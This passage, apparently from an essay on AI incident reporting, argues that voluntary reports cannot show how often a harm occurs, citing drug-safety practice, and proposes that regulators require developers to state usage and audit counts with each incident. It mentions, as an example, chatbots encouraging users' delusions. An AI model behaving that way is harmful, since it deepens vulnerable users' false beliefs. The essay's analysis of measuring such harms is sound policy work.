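More reports would still not show how common a harm is. In drug safety, official guidance advises against calculating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports by doctors and patients, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. The same will be true of AI. Ten reports of a chatbot encouraging a delusion could come from ten cases or from thousands. DoCoMo surveyed its trial group directly, so it knew how many people its percentages referred to. Regulators could get closer to that by requiring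 developers to state, with each incident, how many people were using the model, how many conversations the developer had checked for the same fault, and how many more cases it had found.
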